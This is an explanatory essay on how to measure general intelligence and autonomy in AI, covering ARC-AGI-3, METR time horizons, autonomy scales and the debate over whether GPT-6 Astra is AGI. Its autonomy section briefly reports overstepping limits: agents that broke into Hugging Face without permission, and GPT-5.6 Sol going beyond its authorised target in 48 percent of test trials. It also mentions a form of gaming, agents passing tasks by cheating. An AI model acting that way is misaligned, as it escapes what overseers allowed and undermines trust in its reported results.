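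### Whether a perfect score proves AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra meets this standard and notes that the games, unlike much of real life, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) also denies that the result proves AGI. He calls the result impressive but expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks, and he thinks the key unknown is how robust Astra's models of the games are.

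ARC Prize warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This answers the objection that it invented the limit only after the test was beaten, which arises because three of its tests have now been beaten and it is preparing a fourth. The limit also follows from its definition of AGI, since the games require only a few of the skills that a human can acquire.

A fair sceptic should still give the result some weight, because a system that learns well in general is much more likely than one that doesn't to learn unfamiliar games from scratch in fewer moves than most people. How much more likely depends on what OpenAI trained Astra on. The public games were available for about five months before Astra's release, and a developer could have built thousands of similar ones for practice. If OpenAI did this, Astra would have started the test with a great deal of prior knowledge,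 and the number of actions it took would not show that.

The very low scores at each launch deserve the same scrutiny. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current AI can't, so a new test will start with low scores whether AI in general is close to people or far behind. How long each test lasts is more informative. The first lasted five years, the second about a year, and the third about six months. Three cases don't make a firm trend, and developers paid far more attention to the later tests, but the shortening times are hard to explain if models only repeat what they have memorised.

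When o3 beat the first ARC-AGI test, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is principled, but it depends on how inventive the task writers are. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, could depart from it. Faisal reports that the new test will measure whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas. If only unusually inventive people can pass it, ARC Prize will have raised the standard from matching ordinary people to matching the best.

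### Stronger tests of learning

The simplest improvement is to use tasks written after the model's training ended. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The training data can't have included guides to that game, but the game is a sequel, and the internet is full of advice about the original. Testers therefore need tasks that are both recent and of a new kind.

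Developers could go further and hold out a whole field. For example, they might remove everything about organic chemistry from the training data, then give the model a textbook and test how well it learns the subject. Comparing it with a second model trained with the chemistry left in would show how far short it fell. This would be expensive, and some chemistry would remain in other texts, such as cookbooks and crime novels.

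Translating a rare language is a substitute that takes less work to set up. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tested models on Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. On a scale from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference translation, the best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro had roughly matched that person when translating into Kalamang. This is good evidence of learning from a book, although the comparison includes only one person, and the models had already learned a great deal about other languages.

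Testers should also measure skill at several points during learning. Suppose a person wins 10 percent of games after one practice game, 40 percent after ten and 70 percent after fifty, while a system wins 40, 45 and 50 percent. The system would come out ahead in a test after one game but behind in a test after fifty. Measuring at all three points shows that the system started with more knowledge and then learned more slowly.

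Chollet's definition measures practice in information and ignores money, but an employer would care about both. Astra needed fewer actions than people did, but its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. Even if that run had covered all 110 games outside the public set, it would have cost $171 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers no more than about $18 a game.

Retention is the hardest part to test, because models with fixed weights keep nothing unless software saves it. Frieder's agent keeps its files for a run of at most nine hours. In a better test, an agent would learn 20 unfamiliar office procedures, do other work for several weeks, and then have to carry out one of the 20 without warning. The agent could keep notes, but it would have to find the right note among hundreds and notice if it was out of date. If the developer also updates the weights during those weeks, testers should recheck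 the agent's older skills, since training a neural network on new material can damage what it learned before.

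## Autonomy: how much a system does without people

A system that learns new work quickly may still need a person to assign the work, correct it along the way and judge the result. Developers define this independence differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a model to direct its own processes and choice of tools. A program that reliably carried out a plan written by a person might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

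### Five parts an evaluator can observe

Suppose a company uses an agent to move its customer records to a new database. A person or the agent has to decide that the move is worth making, divide it into steps, notice and repair a batch of addresses that arrives scrambled, decide when the job is finished, and check the result. An evaluator with a full record of the work can see which of them did each task.

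People and AI systems often share the work, as Alpöge and Claude did with the Riemann proof. Google says its Cogentic agents did everything after the first prompt, but other scientists still have to judge whether the agents' papers are any good.

Goals vary in detail. An instruction to move the records doesn't mention that customers should still be able to log in during the move. Uuk and colleagues describe a trade-off between systems that take orders literally, which can do harm nobody wanted, and systems free to work out what people meant, which are harder to control. An agent that fills in missing details well is setting part of the goal, even though a person wrote the instruction.

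Deciding when to stop is an easily overlooked part of autonomy. A person has to find out what is missing when an agent declares success too early, and has to pay for the extra computing when it never stops. If the person running a test ends each attempt when the answer looks right, the agent has not shown that it can make this decision.

### Permission and ability

A system may be capable of something it isn't allowed to do. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face but had no permission to do so. A system may also be allowed to do something it does badly, as when a shop lets a chatbot issue refunds without review and it gets many of them wrong.

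Ability and permission need different evidence. Testers have to withhold help to see whether a system can succeed alone. They can learn what it is allowed to do from its access rights and from which actions need a person's approval. Approvals can make a system look less autonomous than it is. If a person approves 200 actions and never changes anything, the system would probably have done the same work without them.

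Whether a system stays within its permissions is a separate question from how much it can do without people. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, describes a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra is the more capable model, so lower ability doesn't explain its result. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around an incident it already knew about, and a model could still overstep in some other way. Even zero cases in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent.

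### Scales of autonomy

Two proposals grade autonomy from 0 to 5. "Levels of AGI" includes a separate autonomy scale. In "Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance", Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapt their scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation.

| Level | "Levels of AGI" | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Acts only as a person dictates |
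| 1 | Tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Does one task; a person directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when a person asks | Does a range of tasks; a person stays ready to take over |
| 3 | Collaborator: person and system coordinate as equals | Does most tasks; a person contributes to critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert: the system leads; a person gives guidance or does subtasks | Does every task in certain circumstances; a person oversees the rest |
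| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Does every task without oversight |

Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but that people may sensibly choose a lower level for a given job. Their scale therefore describes how people use a system at least as much as what it could do alone. Both scales also reduce the five parts to one number. An agent that plans its own work and leaves the checking to a person could get the same level as one that follows a person's plan and checks its own results, although they would fail in different ways.

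Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate autonomy from three other properties. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. An AI that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that can carry them out. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple aim directly to balancing many subgoals and interpreting vague objectives. Generality ranges from a single speciality (G.1), through a family of related tasks (G.2) and several different fields (G.3), to every human mental task (G.5).

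The efficacy rating depends on whether the environment stays closed. A system confined to a simulation gets a low or middling rating, however freely it acts there, because its actions have no direct effect outside. The models that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, and an evaluator who had rated them on that basis would have badly underestimated them.

The next table rates five systems on separate scales of capability, generality and autonomy. The Waymo car's ratings come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The ratings for the chess engine, chatbot and coding agent follow their ratings of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The rating for the team of agents is a rough judgement based on Cogentic.

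| System | Capability at its own work | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Beats every human player | One game (G.1) | Chooses every move; people start and end games (A.3) |
| Waymo car | Has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Driving (G.2) | Drives alone where permitted; may ask for remote help (A.4) |
| Chatbot answering single questions | Expert on many questions, wrong on some easy ones | Many fields (G.3) | Writes each answer; a person asks, judges and acts (A.2) |
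| Coding agent | Often completes software tasks that take a skilled person days | Several fields, strongest in software (G.3) | Plans, writes and repairs code; a person sets the task and makes key decisions (A.3) |
| Team of agents working for days | Can produce research papers; quality varies | Several fields (G.3) | Divides and completes the work after one prompt (A.4) |

The chess engine is the most capable system in the table but plays only one game, while the chatbot can answer questions in many fields but has the least autonomy. The chess engine and the coding agent have the same autonomy level because the scale measures how much of its own job a system does alone. Choosing a chess move and repairing a large program are very different jobs, so an A.3 rating in one is little evidence of how the system would do in the other. The chatbot and the coding agent could also use the same model,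 in which case the difference in autonomy would come from the software and permissions around it.

### Waymo's cars

Waymo's cars show how far autonomy can go in one bounded activity. A passenger picks the destination, and the car chooses the route, drives it, deals with other traffic and decides when it has arrived. The cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

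Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But the analysis covers a great deal of driving with nobody at the wheel, so it is much stronger evidence of autonomy than a demonstration on a chosen route.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of two recalls that month had no fix yet.

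California's order changed what the cars were allowed to do without changing their abilities. The incidents also showed that the cars could fail to recognise that they were somewhere they shouldn't be. This is a failure to notice errors, and crash figures don't capture it because the cars did not crash. A system can drive well for millions of miles in ordinary conditions and still need a person to tell it when conditions are unusual.

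### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure for agents that work on computers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using this kind of measurement to gauge goal complexity, and METR also denies that it shows how long an agent can act on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a horizon indicate a task's difficulty by how long a person would take to do it. An agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster.

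METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it used in early 2026 had about 230, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that two people finish in two hours and eight hours counts as four hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

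Agents then attempt each task, usually six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Staff look for attempts that passed by cheating and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line that falls from nearly certain success on very short tasks to nearly certain failure on very long ones:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *s* is how steeply the agent's success falls with each doubling of *t*. The 50 percent horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the right-hand side is 0 and success is as likely as failure.

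Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Its 80 percent horizon is then about 3.2 hours. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, the number of times 16 hours must be halved to reach about 3.2 hours. On the same curve, the agent would have a 65 percent chance of success on an 8-hour task and a 35 percent chance on a 32-hour one.

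The fivefold gap between the two readings is typical of the results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the method. The gap matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because a person has to check the work of an agent that fails half the time. Extending the example to 99 percent reliability gives a horizon of less than five minutes. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more short tasks.

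An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR sets the goal and a program checks the result, but the agent has to divide the work, repair its errors and decide when to stop. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence about those three of the five parts, at least in software.

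### The readings in 2026

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, at about five hours. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and considered 40 hours a fairly high outcome. By March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Because of that estimate, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too low.

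In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated at 16 hours or more with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that the newest models could do most of its tasks, leaving few that could show how much better a stronger model was.

METR published an enlarged test on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra reached what Cotra had considered a high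 outcome for the end of the year. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the doubling time of about seven months that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025.

The enlarged test also includes more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

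METR's main tasks leave two parts of autonomy to people, deciding what is worth doing and checking the work. Designing a useful test involves deciding what is worth doing, and grading an argument is a form of checking, so the weak results are a good reason not to read a week-long horizon as a week of independent work. However, two tasks are a small sample. The test-design result would also be more informative if compared with the share of human proposals that the same staff consider useful, since most first ideas for a test are probably bad.

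### Objections to the time horizon

The most common complaint about METR's tasks is that they are too tidy, and METR largely agrees. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, and often can't be scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It does not think an eight-hour horizon means that AI can do every job a person does in a day, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply something close to that.

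Technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to quantify the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing horizons on research work inside OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons expected for the same models. At 80 percent reliability, the expected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the expected horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

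Naam takes the expected horizons from an extrapolation based on a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and not from METR measurements, so part of the gap could come from the extrapolation. Another part could come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 21 percent of a company's requests were impossible for anybody, even a perfect agent could never reach 80 percent success, and its 80 percent horizon would be zero. Still, only a large error could explain a factor of 33, and the direction of the gap fits METR's own finding about messy work.

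Another objection is that a few long tasks largely determine the results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time of publication. If those tasks had equal weight, one more success would raise the score in that range by seven percentage points. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which developers already train models to do, so progress on them may not carry over to other work.

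In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calls the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time-horizon estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, roughly 15 percent of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores were genuine.

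The shape of the fitted curve can cause a better record to produce a shorter 50 percent horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallow, which stretched it out at the long end. Without them, the curve became steeper, and the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A change of a few hours in one model's 50 percent horizon therefore may not mean much.

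The human timings are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those with overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30 percent, but it can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60 percent. METR also thinks its timings are longer than an expert who already knew the project would need.

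Other errors make the time horizons too short. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, so a task that one person finished in four hours and two others abandoned after eight counts as a four-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the whole trend up or down without changing how fast it rises. ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis did not test.

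Equal increases on the chart may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes. The leading models were already well past the range in 2026, so it can't explain that year's growth.

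The objections weaken the individual horizon estimates more than the trend. There is good evidence that agents can do much longer software tasks alone than they could a year earlier. That evidence does not support an exact number of hours well, nor conclusions about work that isn't clearly specified.

### What would show broad autonomy

Jobs in which each step depends on what earlier steps revealed, such as investigating why a factory's products keep failing, would be better evidence of autonomy than long running times. A team of agents can stay busy for days on many short, separate problems without having to keep to a complicated plan. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them separately.

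Testers should give an agent jobs that would each take a professional several weeks, in several unrelated fields, perhaps software, accounting, event planning and historical research. The instructions should be as vague as a real client's. Specialists should judge the work without knowing whether a person or an AI did it. The testers should decide beforehand what counts as success, and they should report every attempt.

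Some tests already use real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. These tasks are more realistic than programming puzzles, but they come from only one employer.

The testers would also need to log every human intervention, including answers to questions, approvals, corrections, restarts and changes to the harness, and how long each took. They would need the same log for professionals doing the same jobs, because professionals also ask their clients questions. If an agent needed six hours of a client's attention on a 200-hour job and a professional needed ten, it would be strange to count the six hours against the agent.

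Counting interventions can mislead because a single message pointing out that the agent is solving the wrong problem may matter more than 50 routine approvals. To measure how much each intervention mattered, testers can save the agent's files and history just before it, then run the agent several times from that point without the person's help. If the agent still succeeds nine times in ten, the help made little difference, and the more often it fails, the more it depended on the person.

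## Whether general intelligence has already arrived, and who decides

Some researchers think that AI systems already have general intelligence and don't need to pass any further tests to prove it. The best-known case for this view is a comment article that *Nature* published in February 2026. It was the work of the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Erika Johnson describes their argument in an article for their university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes several passages. The argument has four premises:

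1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the mental tasks that a person can, in many fields and with strong performance in each.
2. It does not have to be perfect, master every field, work like a human mind or surpass people.
3. The best language models already perform this well.
4. People judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, so they should judge machines the same way.

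The article anticipated many objections, so the replies from Chen and colleagues below come from the article itself.

### The definition

Chen and colleagues start from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They draw no exact line between the two kinds of system, because they think any such line would be arbitrary.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, calls the definition circular, because "cognitive tasks" often means tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from imitation. Defining gold as a yellow metal would have the same problem, since pyrite is yellow too.

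The circularity is easy to fix, because Chen and colleagues list the fields they mean (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work), and testers can set tasks in all of them without a theory of intelligence. Relying on clear cases is a bigger problem, because a language model isn't a clear case. It is far more general than a calculator, but its abilities are more uneven than a person's, so two people who agree about the calculator and the person could still disagree about the model.

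Another objection is that Chen and colleagues changed the meaning of the term. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that good results on a set of tasks are a weaker standard. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which makes people think of Commander Data from *Star Trek*. The early book on AGI did include learning to solve problems that a system's makers hadn't foreseen in its description of the term. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition put more emphasis on usefulness in almost any operation that needs a human mind, so the term never had a single original standard.

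### What the definition leaves out

A standard for general intelligence need not require perfection, since no person is perfect. Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, but Chen and colleagues point out that people have false memories and biases. A commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own answers might be wrong, and that a model's errors are unpredictable.

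Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study with a similar result. People and models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models tended to answer confidently. This is a better objection than the complaint that models make mistakes. Knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a mental task that most people can do to some extent, so it counts under Chen and colleagues' definition.

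They also think a body is unnecessary for general intelligence, and give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias". Daniel Story replies on Daily Nous that their definition is itself based on what humans can do, and that some of those tasks involve controlling movement. The dispute is about which tasks a definition should cover. A definition can leave out physical tasks, as many now do, but a system that meets it may then be unable to do a plumber's job.

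The dispute about autonomy is harder to settle. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the legal philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, one contributor objects that a generally intelligent system would have to work out for itself what is worth doing in unfamiliar, open-ended situations, where nobody has said what the task is. Another replies that models already set themselves smaller goals while solving problems, and that companies have good safety reasons not to let them go further.

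Both sides have a point, because acting without a prompt and judging which goals are worth pursuing are separate abilities. The first is autonomy, and an adviser who only answers questions can be brilliant without it. The second is a mental task like any other, and testers can ask a model to do it. METR did something close to this when it had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result counts against the models' generality even if general intelligence doesn't require autonomy.

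OpenAI's charter does require autonomy, since it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems". Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about general intelligence even if AGI in OpenAI's sense has not arrived.

They treat slow learning much the same way. A chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who needed one year. This is true of chess, but it doesn't help with a job nobody has done before, which is the case Chollet's definition is about.

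### The evidence that models qualify

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They concluded in February that the best models had reached the expert tier.

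In a Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Johnson reports that in a 2025 test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they chose the real person. Judges who were wrong that often were probably relying on misleading cues. The result is strong evidence that the model could hold a convincing conversation, but it doesn't measure how well the model would do at anything else.

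At the expert tier, most of the evidence comes from problems with definite answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that developers train models on benchmarks or close copies of them, and that models that do well on medical tests can become unstable when the questions change slightly. Chen and colleagues reply that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates across tests, which is true only if the tests have different weaknesses.

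Leiter says models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions, and judges sometimes leave their political or policy reasons out of those opinions. Another contributor answered that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That may be right, but the definition is about what a system can do. Predicting what a court will decide is part of a lawyer's work, and a model that lacks the necessary information will do it badly. Testers could settle this by having models and experienced lawyers predict the outcomes of pending appeals.

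Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Chen and colleagues say that profit and efficiency are possible results of intelligence, not part of it. The estimate is also weak evidence because it depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI and on what systems could do when Acemoglu made it.

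Some of the other criticisms are out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks and that their mathematical successes were on isolated, sometimes obscure problems. Since then, agents have started to complete software tasks that take a person about a week, and Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their point that models depend on people has held up better, since Alpöge chose that problem and steered the work.

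The evidence since February therefore strengthens the case for the expert tier in mathematics and software, but it does much less to show that models can do *almost all* the mental tasks people can. Even supporters qualify the claim. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here* calls the article "rather excellent", but he describes the intelligence as jagged in his title.

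### The same standard for people and machines

Chen and colleagues note that people infer whether others understand from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. People often do this on much less evidence than models have already provided.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, answers with a thought experiment. Somebody could in principle store a suitable reply to every possible message in an enormous table. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would behave just like an intelligent person without being intelligent at all.

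This is a good argument against defining intelligence as behaviour, but it hardly affects behaviour's value as evidence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ messages of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only one message in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, nobody could build the table. Maudlin accepts that the table is impractical and says he is making a conceptual point.

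His other, more useful argument is that knowing an answer came from an unaided human is relevant information, just as a shopper who knew that a store sold convincing fake fruit would stop judging fruit by its appearance. The same behaviour can be strong evidence about a person and weak evidence about a model. Suppose that people who would make competent lawyers pass a law exam with probability 0.9, and other people with probability 0.1. A pass then favours competence by a likelihood ratio of 9. If a model without a lawyer's wider skills would still pass with probability 0.6, because it had trained on thousands of similar questions, the ratio is only 1.5.

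It is fair to judge people and machines by the same method, but the same result may not mean the same thing for both. The difference is smaller for problems that nobody had solved before, because past papers don't help much with them.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that engineers know language models work by statistically predicting text, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for. No machine could meet this standard, because every machine's behaviour comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would suggest that people weren't intelligent either. Bergen also disputes that the explanation exists, saying of language models that "we do not understand why we were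 successful".

Feser compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick, the audience knows that it isn't real magic, because the performer's methods can only produce an imitation. He considers this a conceptual point, not a hypothesis to test against evidence. One of his readers asked whether the argument implies that computers will never be able to do certain things. If it doesn't, a machine could do every human job and still count as an imitation, and the argument would have no bearing on what AI systems can do.

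### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, he did not say what he meant by AGI. He gave the number of Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train GPT-6 Astra and said 400,000 more were coming. He had used at least two definitions before. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that he and Nvidia had defined it as scoring in the top tier on professional and standardised exams. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his definition in March involved building a company worth $1 billion.

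These definitions give very different dates for the arrival of AGI. Models were already getting expert-level results on many exams when Chen and colleagues wrote their article, so by the exam standard AGI probably came before Astra. Building a billion-dollar company is much harder, and Huang offered no evidence that Astra could do it.

Greg Brockman says in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but he leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He told Stratechery in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about other people's standards, which he didn't specify.

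Neither statement is much evidence about Astra. Huang sells chips to OpenAI and Brockman helps run the company, so both had reason to praise the model whether or not it was AGI. Brockman has seen far more of the model than the public has, which gives his opinion some weight, but without a definition of AGI nobody else can check it.

The AGI Society tried to supply the missing tests by assessing Astra against the main ones researchers have proposed. It found direct results for some of them. ARC Prize had tested Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and OpenAI had published scores on benchmarks of mathematics, computer use, programming and professional work. These include 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work.

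For other tests, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. These tests included Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. An earlier model's success is fairly good evidence that Astra would also succeed, though a newer model can be worse at some things. Astra had no direct results on other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

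Several of the proposed tests require more than a language model. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Nilsson's employment test is whether machines could do the jobs people do for pay. Someone who thinks AGI covers only mental work can ignore a missing result on the coffee test, but a missing result on the employment test matters a great deal under OpenAI's charter.

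The AGI Society also separated Astra's results from those of other systems. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped put it into a form that a computer could check.

### The ten-task test

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to a test that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on long before Astra existed.

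Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. Seven of them are things that a skilled person might do:

- follow a new film well enough to summarise it and answer questions about it
- do the same with a new novel
- write short biographies without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
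- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, all with little or no human help.

If a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 / 22,000).

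Because the bet requires eight tasks, a system that did all seven of the ordinary ones would still fail unless it also did one of the prize-level tasks, which hardly any human could do. One reader of the bet objected that these tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and Forrester makes the same complaint. The bet is too demanding as a test of whether AI matches ordinary people. It is better suited to its stated purpose, since Marcus drew some of the tasks from an essay about matching the best humans.

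The wording might also let Brundage win with different systems doing different tasks, because it refers to "AI systems" that can do eight of them.

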